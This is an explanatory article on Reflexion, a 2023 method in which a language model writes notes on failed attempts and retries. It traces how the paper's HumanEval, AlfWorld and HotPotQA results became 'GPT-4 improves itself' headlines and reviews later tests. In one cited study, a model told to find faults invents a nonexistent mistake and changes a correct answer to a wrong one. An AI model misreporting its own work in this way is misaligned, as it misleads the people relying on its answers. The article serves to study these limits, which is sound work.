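# Reflexion and the 2023 claim that GPT-4 can improve itself

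## The March 2023 preprint and how its retry loop works

Reflexion is a method for having a language model retry a task it has failed. The model writes a short note on what went wrong, then tries again with the note added to its instructions. In spring 2023, a blog post reported that the method had raised GPT-4's score on a coding test, and videos and science sites presented this as GPT-4 improving itself.

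To judge that claim, it helps to know which parts of a language model can change at all, and which of them Reflexion touches.

### Weights, context and prompting

A language model takes in text and continues it, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the model, and a large model has billions of them. To set them, a training program feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicted the next piece, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. Researchers call each adjustment a gradient update. The context is the text the model has to work from when it produces an answer, such as a question, instructions or a few examples. It affects that answer but doesn't change the weights.

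Someone who wants better work from a model can train it further, which changes the weights, or prompt it differently, which changes only the context. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, reports results from putting worked examples of a task into the context. On a question-answering test called CoQA, the score rose from 81.5 with no examples to 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, all without changing the weights. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this "in-context learning". The word "learning" can mislead here, because the effect disappears as soon as someone clears the context.

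A language model can also take actions. In a text game, a small program reads the model's output as a command ("go to desk 1"), runs it, and adds the game's reply to the context. The model then uses that context to produce its next command. This set-up is called an agent. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model with frozen weights mix its commands with written "thoughts", lines of reasoning that do nothing in the game but stay in the context for later steps. Reflexion is a layer on top of agents like this one.

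### The loop, step by step

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Labash and Gopinath, 2023) first went online as a preprint on 20 March 2023. The experiments in that version used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5; GPT-4 and a coding benchmark appeared only in later versions. In the README for their early code, Shinn and colleagues called Reflexion "a simple retry technique" and stressed that it was not a replacement for ReAct.

They tested the agent mainly in AlfWorld, a text-based simulated household that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *ALFWorld* (2020). The game lists the furniture in a room, and the agent must go to each piece to find out what is on or in it. Some tasks require the agent to put one or two objects in a given place. Others require it to clean, heat or cool an object before placing it, or to examine an object under a lamp. When a command fails, the game prints "Nothing happens" without giving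 a reason.

In AlfWorld the Reflexion loop runs like this:

1. The agent attempts the task in the ReAct manner. This is one trial.
2. The game engine supplies the feedback signal, which is binary: the task is complete or it isn't.
3. If the agent repeats the same action and keeps getting the same reply, or if it passes 30 actions, a hand-written rule stops the trial and calls for a reflection.
4. The model reads the record of the failed trial and writes a reflection.
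5. The game resets, with every object back where it started.
6. The agent tries again with its reflections in the context. It keeps three at most, so a fourth pushes out the oldest.

The rule in step 3 exists because the game signals only success, so an agent that wanders forever never gets a message that it has failed. Repetition is a sensible thing to watch for because Shridhar and colleagues had already noticed that an agent which always picks its likeliest command tends to repeat the same wrong one, since the reply "Nothing happens" carries so little information.

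Step 4 is the new part. The authors write it as

$$\text{reflection} = \text{LLM}(\text{state},\ \text{reward},\ \text{trajectory},\ \text{memory})$$

LLM is the language model, here prompted to give a diagnosis instead of a command. The state is the agent's situation when the trial stopped. The reward is the feedback signal, either 0 or 1. The trajectory is the full record of the trial's thoughts, commands, and replies from the game. The memory holds the reflections from earlier trials at the same task.

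The reward is a single bit that doesn't show where the trial went wrong, so the model has to guess the cause from the trajectory. The only check on this guess in the loop is whether the next trial succeeds.

### The mug and the desk lamp

The preprint's worked example is an AlfWorld task to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The room has two desks, six drawers, six shelves, a bed, a safe and a few other things.

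In the first trial, the agent goes through the drawers and then reaches desk 1, where the game lists a mug and a desk lamp. It picks up the mug, then starts searching for a lamp even though the game has just listed one. It first tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and nothing happens. It then goes to desk 2, which holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. The model nevertheless writes that it has now found a desk lamp, and it twice issues the command to use it. Nothing happens either time, and the trial fails.

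According to the reflection that follows, the agent failed because it searched in the wrong order and should have looked for the lamp before the mug. The reflection also includes the lamp's location, desk 1, and a plan to go there in the next trial, find the lamp, then look for the mug.

In the second trial the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

It's a neat demonstration, but the diagnosis in the note is poor. The order of the search was not the problem, and in the second trial the agent ignores the advice about order and takes the mug first. The agent benefited from one fact copied from the failed trial, that the lamp is on desk 1, which was still true because the reset put everything back in the same place. The authors attribute the failure to inefficient planning in the example's caption, but in their discussion they treat the same run as a hallucination,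 meaning that the agent acted on something false.

The form of the note also has a source in the prompt, which includes a hand-written sample reflection about a bowl and a desk lamp. The model's note on the mug matches that sample almost word for word. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) makes the match look less like a coincidence. It traced ReAct's success in AlfWorld to the close resemblance between the prompt's examples and the task, and found that small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could disrupt that success. The paper examined ReAct's commands and thoughts, not Reflexion's notes, so it doesn't settle how much the sample contributed here. Still, the mug example is only weak evidence that the model can work out for itself why it failed.

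On the same task, the plain ReAct agent, retrying without notes, succeeded on its sixth trial. The note seems to have saved four trials.

### What carries over, and to where

Reflexion does not change the model's weights between trials. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026), a study of logs from later Reflexion runs, states that there are no gradient updates and that any learning happens through the context. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes the whole apparatus as "just a text file of self-critiques". According to the instructions for the code Shinn and colleagues released, users produce a baseline run by turning off the setting that stores the reflections, and the model stays the same.

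Each note in the text file can help only with the task it was written for, which makes the file narrower than the word "memory" suggests. A review of the released code by the Commonplace project, also titled *Reflexion*, quotes the relevant lines. The AlfWorld program keeps a separate list of notes for each task, adds a note only after a failure at that task, and shows the model only the last three. It never merges the lists or searches across them, so an agent that has worked through 133 households starts the last one with no notes. The coding experiments, which were added later, also start every problem with empty lists.

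*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) also described Reflexion as repeated retries on a single task, and noted that agents of this kind often lack memory across tasks. To add that memory, ExpeL uses Reflexion's loop to collect successes and failures on training tasks, then has a model distil them into general rules for tasks it hasn't seen. This is closer to what most people mean by learning from experience, although it too leaves the model's weights unchanged.

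Within one task, a note persists whether or not it is right. Dixit and colleagues examined logs from another task with a mug and a desk lamp, in which mistaken notes about the locations of objects kept recurring. That agent needed 13 trials.

### What the scores count

Shinn and colleagues ran an agent on 134 AlfWorld tasks, with up to 12 trials each. The agent solved 63% on the first trial. With plain retries, where the game resets and the agent starts over without a note, the total reached 75%. With reflections, it reached 97%, or 130 tasks.

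These scores are cumulative. A task counts as solved if the agent completes it in any trial, and the feedback signal after each trial determines which tasks need another. The agent completes 63% of household tasks on the first try, and the 97% figure includes retries. The fair measure of what the notes added is the gap between 75% with plain retries and 97% with notes, since both had the same number of tries. The agent failed about 50 tasks at first; plain retries recovered about 16 of them, and retries with notes recovered about 46.

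The 75% is more interesting than it looks. Suppose each trial were an independent draw with a 63% chance of success. The share of tasks solved within $k$ trials would then be

$$1 - (1 - 0.63)^k$$

which is already 86% at two trials and above 99.9% at twelve. Plain retries came nowhere near that. The failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks, where the agent went wrong in much the same way each time. This is the situation in which a note can be worth a lot even if its diagnosis is bad, because it changes the context and so breaks the repetition. And when the note happens to contain the location of the lamp, it shortens the search too. That matters under a limit of 30 actions, given that some AlfWorld tasks take even an expert program more than 50 steps, according to Yao and colleagues.

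The baseline was fairly low. Yao and colleagues had already reported that GPT-3 with ReAct solved 78.4% of the same 134 tasks with one attempt at each, more than version 1's agent solved with all its plain retries. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Yao and colleagues used the best of several sets of prompt examples, and the model variant and the limit on actions may also have differed. Still, Reflexion may have had more room to improve because its baseline was weak. Shinn and colleagues did say that they weren't aiming for state-of-the-art accuracy in the AlfWorld comparison. They were comparing an agent with and without notes, and a weak baseline matters less for that comparison.

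The second experiment used 100 questions from HotPotQA, a collection of questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent could search Wikipedia. The base agent answered 34% correctly. The paper reports 51% for Reflexion in its abstract but 54% in its body.

Here the feedback signal came from comparing the agent's answer with the correct one. The agent never saw the correct answer, but it learned when its own was wrong, which for some questions is almost enough to identify the right one. For example, Yao and colleagues' prompts include a HotPotQA question about which of two magazines started first. An agent that picks the wrong magazine can switch to the other on the next trial without any insight into its reasoning. Outside a benchmark, a person with a real question has no answer key to check the agent's answers against.

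Reflexion also reports a third experiment, which went badly. It used WebShop, a simulated online store with more than a million real products, where the agent has to find and buy an item that fits a customer's request. The score rose only from 33% to 35%, and the authors stopped the runs. In one failed purchase shown in the appendix, the customer wants a dairy-free apple variety pack of chips for under $30, and the agent buys lentil chips for $100. In its note, the agent correctly identifies the overspending but then proposes searching for "variety pack of chips", which is vaguer than the query that had just failed.

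In the revised paper, Shinn and colleagues attributed the result to the amount of exploration WebShop requires. The game's replies show an AlfWorld agent what it can act on, whereas a WebShop agent has to come up with a better search query, and the reflections did little to help it do that.

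## The GPT-4 coding score and the headlines of March and April 2023

The GPT-4 coding score that made Reflexion widely known came from "Reflecting on Reflexion", a blog post by Shinn and Gopinath, and from a code repository separate from the March preprint's. None of the preprint's experiments used GPT-4.

Shinn (2023), in *Mastering HumanEval with Reflexion*, described that repository as a "spin-off project" inspired by the paper. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Willison (2023) quoted the announcement on his weblog that day. Shinn created the repository eight days later, on 22 March, and uploaded its images the same day. Shinn's blog post seems to have appeared between 20 March, when the preprint it discusses went online, and 26 March, when the repository's README, which links to the post, was last edited.

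### How the agent tested its own code

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI researchers wrote by hand and published in 2021. Each problem describes what a function should do, and the model has to write the function. Hidden tests then run it on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. The score is

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{c}{164}$$

where $c$ is the number of problems for which the one program submitted passes all its hidden tests.

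In AlfWorld and HotPotQA, the loop received feedback after every trial on whether the agent had really succeeded. A coding agent with access to the hidden tests would have had the same advantage, so Shinn had GPT-4 write its own tests. The loop treats a program as good enough once it passes those tests. In the README, Shinn called this "a relaxation on the internal success criteria" of the preprint.

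For example, a problem might ask for the median of a list. GPT-4 might write two tests, one expecting 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and another expecting 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. Its first draft might sort the list and return a single middle element, even when the list has an even length and the two middle elements should be averaged. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the draft on both lists, and the second test fails because the draft returns 3. GPT-4 receives that result, writes a reflection about even-length lists, and revises the function. Once its own tests pass or the loop reaches its limit, the program is graded on the hidden tests.

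This is closer to real programming than the preprint's experiments were, since a programmer usually has no answer key either. But the method can fail if GPT-4's tests are wrong or incomplete. If GPT-4 had wrongly put 2 as the median of 1, 2, 3, 4, the loop would have rejected a correct function and pushed GPT-4 towards a wrong one. If it had written only the first test, the loop would have accepted the faulty draft. Shinn wrote that with GPT-4 the "accuracy bottleneck" was shifting from writing correct code to writing correct tests. The narrator of *GPT 4 Can Improve Itself*, a video on the YouTube channel AI Explained, read out this remark in early April.

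A pass@1 score doesn't show how much the model wrote before submitting its answer. A plain GPT-4 run produces one draft per problem and submits it. The Reflexion agent also submits one program per problem, but GPT-4 may first write a set of tests, several drafts and several reflections. In the README, Shinn warned that the "significant API charges", along with limited access to GPT-4, might keep individual developers from rerunning the experiment.

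### What the gain was measured against

The blog post reported a score of 67% for plain GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-4 with Reflexion, or about 110 and 144 of the 164 problems. The rise is 21 percentage points, a relative increase of about 31%, which is presumably where the "30%" in the headlines came from. The relative figure is correct, but a reader could take "30% more accurate" to mean a rise of 30 points, from 67% to 97%. Coincidentally, 97% is the AlfWorld score from a different experiment with a different model.

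The 67% figure comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Within days of the model's release, however, Microsoft researchers with early access reported 82% for plain GPT-4 in a paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Against that baseline, 88% is a gain of 6 points, or about 10 problems.

| Baseline for plain GPT-4 | Problems solved | Gain to 88%, in points | Extra problems | Relative gain |
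|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (OpenAI) | about 110 | 21 | about 34 | 31% |
| 82% (Microsoft researchers) | about 134 | 6 | about 10 | 7% |

The narrator of the AI Explained video had heard about the 82% from people he called "well-versed insiders", and he asked Shinn about it. By the narrator's account, Shinn replied that the prompts might have differed, or that the Microsoft researchers might have had access to the raw GPT-4 model. The researchers warn in their paper that OpenAI kept developing GPT-4 after their experiments and that their numbers were estimates of its potential. Shinn also said that the relative gain is what matters in either case, and that GPT-4 can improve on whichever baseline you start with.

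The first half of this is reasonable, but the second half assumes something that has to be tested. A better prompt and a reflection loop may well help GPT-4 solve the same problems. Of the 34 or so that Reflexion appeared to add, a version of GPT-4 that scores 82% by itself would already solve about 24, if the two sets overlap. Running the same model with the same prompts, with and without the loop, would show how much the loop adds. Shinn had the tools to do this, since the repository has a script for a "simple" run alongside the one for Reflexion, and the README mentions a rerun of "both trials". But the headlines used the number that matched OpenAI's.

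Later measurements suggest that the baseline was indeed too low. In May 2023, a developer who benchmarked several models on HumanEval got about 73% from plain GPT-4. Two others reported about 85%, and at least one of them attributed the higher score to the prompt. If a well-chosen prompt could reach 85%, the loop's 88% was a modest gain for a lot of extra computation. Shinn also told the narrator that he had just seen results as high as 91%, a score that later appeared in the revised paper.

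### From the blog post to "GPT-4 becomes 30% more accurate"

Among the earliest coverage was Inclined AI's *GPT-4 + Self-Reflection*, a newsletter from the last week of March, which gave the coding result almost correctly, as 88% against 66%. Reflexion does not produce a new version of a model, but the newsletter presented it as a way for models to "learn and update" without constant retraining, and suggested that GPT-5 could become GPT-5.1 and 5.2 this way.

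On 30 March, the magazine Mindplex published *Improve GPT-4's Performance by 30% with This Self-Reflective Agent Technique!*, in which Farrell (2023) reported that the agent could improve GPT-4 "by an astounding 30%". Farrell named AlfWorld and HotPotQA as the tests and didn't mention HumanEval, the only experiment the 30% could have come from. Farrell credited the preprint and another news site, MarkTechPost, so the confusion may have started before this article.

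The AI Explained video came a few days later. It opens with the claim that GPT-4 can improve itself by learning from its mistakes, and that even if the world pauses AI development, "GPT-4 will keep getting smarter". The narrator had done more work than most, reading both the preprint and the blog post, writing to Shinn and raising the baseline problem in the video. But to explain how GPT-4 had beaten its own record, he showed an example from HotPotQA, then a chart and a task from AlfWorld, all of which came from the older models used in the preprint.

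He also quoted the preprint on why the result was new. In the video's transcript, Shinn and colleagues "emphasize" that language models possess an emergent property of self-reflection, which he took to mean that earlier models couldn't do this, or not as well. They wrote "We hypothesize". The changed verb may be a transcription error, but the inference has a bigger problem, because the preprint's evidence for self-reflection came entirely from earlier models. *LLM's get Reflexive* (2023), written by a blogger who heard the news through a video his father sent him, took the same idea from the Substack post, claiming that GPT-4 had crossed a threshold of complexity that earlier GPT models had not.

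By 3 April the science and technology site New Atlas had published the most widely spread version, *GPT-4 becomes 30% more accurate when asked to critique itself*. It gave its source as "Nano Thoughts via AI Explained", meaning Shinn and Gopinath's Substack by way of the video. The article reports the HumanEval numbers correctly, but it also credits GPT-4 with raising its AlfWorld score from "around 73%" to 97% and its HotPotQA score from 34% to 54%. GPT-4 was not tested on either benchmark. The 73% matches neither of the preprint's AlfWorld baselines, and the article gives the size of HotPotQA as 13,000 question-and-answer pairs instead of 113,000. A picture caption presents the AlfWorld result as an example of GPT-4 designing and executing tests, which the coding agent did but which is not part of the household game.

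These slips make the copying easy to trace. A repost on Kowatek's blog (2023), dated 3 April, has the same headline and numbers, but the wording looks automatically paraphrased. "Very neat!" became "Very beautiful!", and the source line became "Explanation of Nano Thinking by AI". On 9 April, Griffin (2023), in *Research shows GPT4 becomes 30 percent better when it critiques itself*, republished the New Atlas text nearly word for word, with the 73%, the 13,000 and the source line intact, and added a line about improving AI systems "without having to recode or redevelop them". A reader who found all three pages might have taken them for separate reports, but they all rest on the New Atlas article, which cited the blog post via a YouTube video.

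Other writers got the models right by reading the preprint. For IFLScience, Felton (2023), in *Researchers Improve ChatGPT By Getting It To Learn From Its Own Mistakes*, attributed the AlfWorld result to agents running on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and described the 88% as an update with GPT-4. Felton's only numerical error was calling the rise "around 21 percent" instead of 21 percentage points. At Futurism, Harrison Dupré, in *AI Seems to Do Better on Tasks When Asked to Reflect*, also named the older models, traced the 88% to the blog post, and quoted the researchers' description of the system as a "slightly-improvised" agent. Harrison Dupré's description of the research as "more or less an exercise in prompt engineering" was among the most accurate that spring.

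At the other end was a video entitled "GPT-4 Can Now IMPROVE Itself Without HUMAN Intervention". According to Video Highlight's summary, it lumped Reflexion together with two other projects: Auto-GPT, a program that has GPT-4 pursue a goal through steps it writes itself, and HuggingGPT, which uses ChatGPT to assign tasks to other models. The title has some basis, because Shinn and colleagues designed the preprint's stopping rule to replace a person who watches the agent and steps in when it goes wrong. But people wrote the loop, the sample reflections and the benchmark problems, and the loop cannot change any of them.

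The story seems to have appeared only on technology and popular-science sites, in newsletters and on YouTube. No major newspaper is known to have carried it, though one may have mentioned it briefly.

### Why the claim spread

The timing of the New Atlas article helped the claim, because GPT-4 was about three weeks old and few people outside OpenAI knew what it could do. Many developers couldn't check the coding result because they had no access to the model.

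In late March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had also published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Both the AI Explained video and the New Atlas article open with that pause. It made the coding result more alarming, because a pause in training might not stop progress if GPT-4 could improve itself. The concern is partly right, since people could still get more out of a finished model by building better software around it. But both openings presented this work by programmers as GPT-4 improving itself.

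According to the AI Explained narrator's paraphrase, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had worked at both Tesla and OpenAI, commented that the result showed we hadn't yet seen GPT-4's maximum capacity. That remark fits the prompting account better than it fits the video's title, because it implies that GPT-4 already had the ability and that a better procedure brought it out.

The headlines exaggerated, but the blog post and the preprint had already used similar language. In the blog post, Shinn and Gopinath wrote that they had reached state-of-the-art results with "decision-making processes once thought to be unique to human intelligence". New Atlas and IFLScience both quoted the line, and IFLScience put it directly under the headline. The preprint is only slightly more restrained. It aims to separate "self-improvement" from success by chance over repeated tries, and it describes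 the AlfWorld result as "self-improved learning".

### Whether "improve itself" was fair

The case against the headline is that the loop changes no weights and carries no notes from one coding problem to the next. It improved only the program that GPT-4 submitted for each problem. A student who corrects a sum before handing in the paper has improved the answer, but we say the student has improved only if they do better on the next paper.

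The best argument that GPT-4 improved itself is that people use a model together with its instructions, its tools and the text in its context, and that combination did write better programs by the end of a problem than at the start. If "GPT-4" means the whole combination, then it does improve at the task in hand, partly by using notes it wrote itself. There is no deep reason to count only a change in weights as improvement, since a person with a good notebook is in a real sense more capable than the same person without one.

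This supports a weaker claim than the headlines made. The improvement lasts only while the agent is working on a given problem, and even then it levels off. In the preprint, Shinn and colleagues ran their agents until two consecutive trials brought no further gain, which happened on HotPotQA between the sixth and seventh trials. The experiments showed a quick rise and then a plateau, not the open-ended process implied by "GPT-4 will keep getting smarter." The 67% and 88% scores compare plain GPT-4 with GPT-4 using Reflexion, a change made by the people who wrote the loop.

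The AI Explained narrator's demonstrations support the same conclusion. He asked GPT-4 for a probability quiz with one correct answer per question, and one question offered both 8/52 and 2/13, which are equal. When he asked whether the quiz met the assignment, GPT-4 said it did. It found the fault only after he had done most of the checking himself and named the exact requirement it had broken.

On 26 March, a week before the New Atlas article, the robotics researcher Eric Jang published a more careful reading in a blog post that compared Reflexion with Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its answers, and the developers then train the model on the revisions, which changes its weights. Jang wrote that Reflexion refines answers "at test time", meaning while the finished model is in use. He compared it to the way the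 Go program AlphaGo searches through possible moves before playing one. The search produces a better move without changing the program's networks. AlphaGo's developers had also used such searches during training, to produce better moves for the networks to learn from, and Jang expected someone to combine the two approaches for language models.

Jang described the feedback less accurately. He introduced Reflexion as self-correction "without any sort of grounded feedback", although the preprint's agents received feedback from the game engine or the answer key whenever they failed. His own trials did omit such feedback, and their results were mixed. When asked whether a poem that was supposed not to rhyme met the assignment, GPT-4 replied that it did rhyme and wrote a better one that still had some rhymes. On a river-crossing puzzle, it identified its mistake but then proposed the same wrong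 first move. When multiplying two five-digit numbers, it replaced one wrong product with another. Jang called these results anecdotal and wrote that the idea needed to be measured on a much larger set of tasks.

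## What the revised paper and later tests found

Between May and October 2023, Shinn and colleagues released three further versions of the preprint, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The revised version was close to a new paper. The coding experiments, which had previously appeared only in a blog post and a repository, became a main result, and the new co-authors included Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan, who had both worked on ReAct. The subtitle changed to "language agents with verbal reinforcement learning". That phrase is a little misleading, because reinforcement learning normally changes a model's weights, but the abstract specifies that Reflexion reinforces agents "not by updating weights, but instead through linguistic feedback".

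### The coding results

The coding loop works as it did in the blog post, with GPT-4 writing up to six tests per problem and revising its program when one fails. For the revised paper, Shinn and colleagues also tested it on MBPP, another collection of short Python problems, and translated parts of HumanEval and MBPP into the programming language Rust. They also collected 40 hard problems from the practice site Leetcode, all published after the cutoff date of GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the solutions.

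| Benchmark | Plain GPT-4 | GPT-4 with Reflexion | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | +10.9 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60.0% | 68.0% | +8.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | −3.0 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | +4.5 |
| Leetcode, hard problems, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% | +7.5 |

The HumanEval baseline in the revised paper is 80.1%, up from 67% in the blog post. This cuts the gain from 21 points to 11, and the relative gain from 31% to about 14%, so the people who doubted the baseline in the spring were right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still compares Reflexion's revised score of 91% with the old 67% baseline, a pairing found in neither the blog post nor the revised paper, and concludes that verbal self-critique can substitute for weight updates.

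The 91% also covers only 161 of the 164 problems. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found that Shinn and colleagues had dropped three problems that come without example tests and had not reported it. The omission has little effect on the score, which would be about 89% even if Reflexion had failed all three. The Leetcode result doubled, but only from three problems to six.

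On MBPP in Python, GPT-4 scored lower with the loop than without it. Shinn and colleagues traced this to the tests GPT-4 wrote to check its own programs. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed all of these tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

Weak tests explain why Reflexion didn't gain much on MBPP, but not why it scored below plain GPT-4. If the tests pass a wrong first draft, the result is the same as plain GPT-4's. To score lower, the loop has to turn correct programs into wrong ones, which can happen when bad tests reject good code. In the paper's results, 59% of the MBPP programs that failed GPT-4's tests were correct, so a failure was more likely to come from a bad test than from a bad program. On HumanEval, the figure was 40%.

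Shinn and colleagues considered this the lesser of the two problems, since GPT-4 may notice while reflecting that a test is wrong and leave the program unchanged. GPT-4 probably didn't do this often enough on MBPP, though some of the three-point drop there could be chance.

### Reflection without a feedback signal

The most informative experiment in the revised paper used only the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust. Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on them with and without parts of the Reflexion loop. GPT-4 solved 60% on its own, 60% with tests but no written reflections, 52% with reflections but no tests, and 68% with both.

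The last figure is lower than the baseline because, without tests, the loop has no signal to stop. GPT-4 had to revise its program in every round, even when the program was already correct, and it broke some of the correct ones. GPT-4 therefore got worse in a setup that comes about as close as any in the paper to testing the headline version of the claim, that GPT-4 gets better by thinking about its own mistakes.

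Fifty problems are too few to settle much, though. The four scores correspond to 30, 30, 34 and 26 problems solved, so the full loop beat plain GPT-4 by only four. Even if it solved every problem that plain GPT-4 solved and four more, all four differences would favor the same system one time in eight by chance alone. The eight-problem gap between reflecting with tests and reflecting without them is somewhat stronger evidence.

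An appendix reports results for other models. StarChat-beta, a smaller open model, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs. On 100 HotPotQA questions, Reflexion raised GPT-4 with ReAct from 39% to 51%. Shinn and colleagues concluded that the ability to specify self-corrections emerges in stronger, larger models. Their results only partly support this, because the older GPT models gained at least as much as GPT-4. With ReAct, GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 26% to 38%, and text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model, rose from 30% to 55%.

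The HotPotQA runs also had the answer key as their feedback signal. In October 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois measured how much that signal was worth. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. In one version, the loop checked each answer against the correct one and stopped once they matched. In the other, which they called intrinsic self-correction, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. They used the same 100 HotPotQA questions as Shinn and colleagues, plus samples from GSM8K (school maths problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). These are GPT-4's scores:

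| Benchmark | First answer | Revised, with the answer key as stop signal | Revised twice, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

With the answer key, the score cannot fall, because the model revises only wrong answers. Without it, the model revises right answers too. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. Huang and colleagues then told it to find problems with its answer. It reported a nonexistent mistake and changed the answer to a wrong one. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a wrong answer.

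*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern on HotPotQA, where prompting models to reflect lowered scores overall. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most or all of a model's candidate answers were wrong, and often did harm when half or more were right. This makes reflection hard to use, because someone who doesn't know the answer won't know which case applies.

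These findings don't mean that Reflexion's coding results were cheating. Shinn and colleagues argued that self-written tests are a more grounded form of self-evaluation, and that the scores therefore count as pass@1. This is a good argument, since programmers test their own work too. Huang and colleagues agreed on the main point. They wrote that running the code is a "perfect verifier" when a problem comes with unit tests, and they recommended using such feedback wherever it exists. They objected to using correct answers in reasoning tasks. The weakness in the coding results is the quality of GPT-4's own tests, as MBPP shows.

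### Comparisons with plain retries

Even when the feedback signal is sound, you can discard a failed program instead of diagnosing it, and generate new ones until one passes. Each reflection uses computation that could have gone toward another attempt.

In June 2023, Olausson, Inala and colleagues compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones, at equal numbers of programs, in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They gave the models the full set of tests so that bad tests would not affect the comparison. Repair did better when GPT-4 started with more programs and made fewer repairs to each. On APPS, a set of harder programming problems, writing ten different programs and repairing each failure once gave a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When GPT-4 wrote only two programs and tried up to ten repairs of each, the pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22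 fresh ones.

Olausson and colleagues suspected that poor diagnoses were limiting GPT-4's repairs, so they had human programmers write the explanations instead. The share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4 could evidently use a good explanation of its mistake, but it often failed to produce one. The note about the mug and the desk lamp also failed to explain the mistake well.

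Kapoor and colleagues ran Reflexion's released code five times on all 164 HumanEval problems. They compared it with plain GPT-4 and with two retry methods, each allowing up to five attempts. The simpler method asks GPT-4 again whenever a program fails the example tests. The other, which they called "warming", also raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random. The costs are for one pass through the benchmark.

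| Method | GPT-4, April 2024 version | Cost | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4, one answer | 89.6% | $1.93 | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 | 80.2% | $8.29 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 | 90.6% | $3.88 |

Reflexion came last both times and cost the most. None of its five runs with the April 2024 model reached the published 91%; the best scored 90.9%. Kapoor and colleagues mostly blamed such gaps on the lack of a standard way to evaluate agents, rather than on mistakes by the developers.

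Some of the retries' advantage over Reflexion may come from better tests, since the retries used the example tests supplied with each problem, while in the revised paper GPT-4 writes its own. But better tests can't explain why Reflexion did no better than plain GPT-4, in the first row, which submitted a single program without running any tests. A likely explanation, which also fits MBPP, is that bad tests led GPT-4 to revise code that was already right. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection helps on harder programming tasks. HumanEval is no longer useful for testing this, because plain GPT-4 already scored close to 90% on it in April 2024, and today's much stronger models score too high for it to show much difference between methods.

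Two papers from July 2026 repeated the equal-compute comparison with small open models. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested seven methods, including Reflexion, on two sets of maths problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The paper compared each method with asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer, using the same number of generated tokens (the fragments of text a model writes one at a time). In 36 comparisons, no method did reliably better than this, and in ten the method did reliably worse. Only two of those ten differences remained reliable after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons.

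Mirzaei's version of Reflexion prompts the model to check its answer and retries only if the model marks it wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model marked its answers right on all 300 questions, so the retry loop never ran. Mirzaei then built a "forced" version that always reflects and retries. On competition maths with the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 63.3%, compared with 73.5% for voting with the same amount of compute.

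Mirzaei's study is a weaker test of Reflexion than readers might expect from its title. Mirzaei gave the methods no information about whether their answers were right, while the agents in Shinn and colleagues' main experiments had a feedback signal. The study is better read as more evidence against intrinsic self-correction, at least in small models not trained to correct themselves.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested small models on code. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 6.1 points lower with reflection than with fresh attempts. At 7 billion parameters the two tied, but reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens. The paper's explanation is that a model shown its own failed program tends to write nearly the same program again. Reflection cut these near-identical rewrites by roughly a third, but starting fresh avoids the problem altogether. In the original AlfWorld runs,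 by contrast, fresh starts repeated the same mistakes and reflection broke the pattern. Whether reflection beats a plain retry may depend largely on how much the retries vary on their own.

### Newer and larger models

*Illusions of reflection* (2025) gave eight models an open-ended task and a second chance after failure. Pass rates rose by about 22 points on average across three reflective prompts and a plain "retry" prompt. The plain prompt did about as well as two of the reflective ones, so some of the apparent learning from mistakes comes simply from having another attempt. In 85% of the reflection attempts, the models repeated the kind of failure they had started with.

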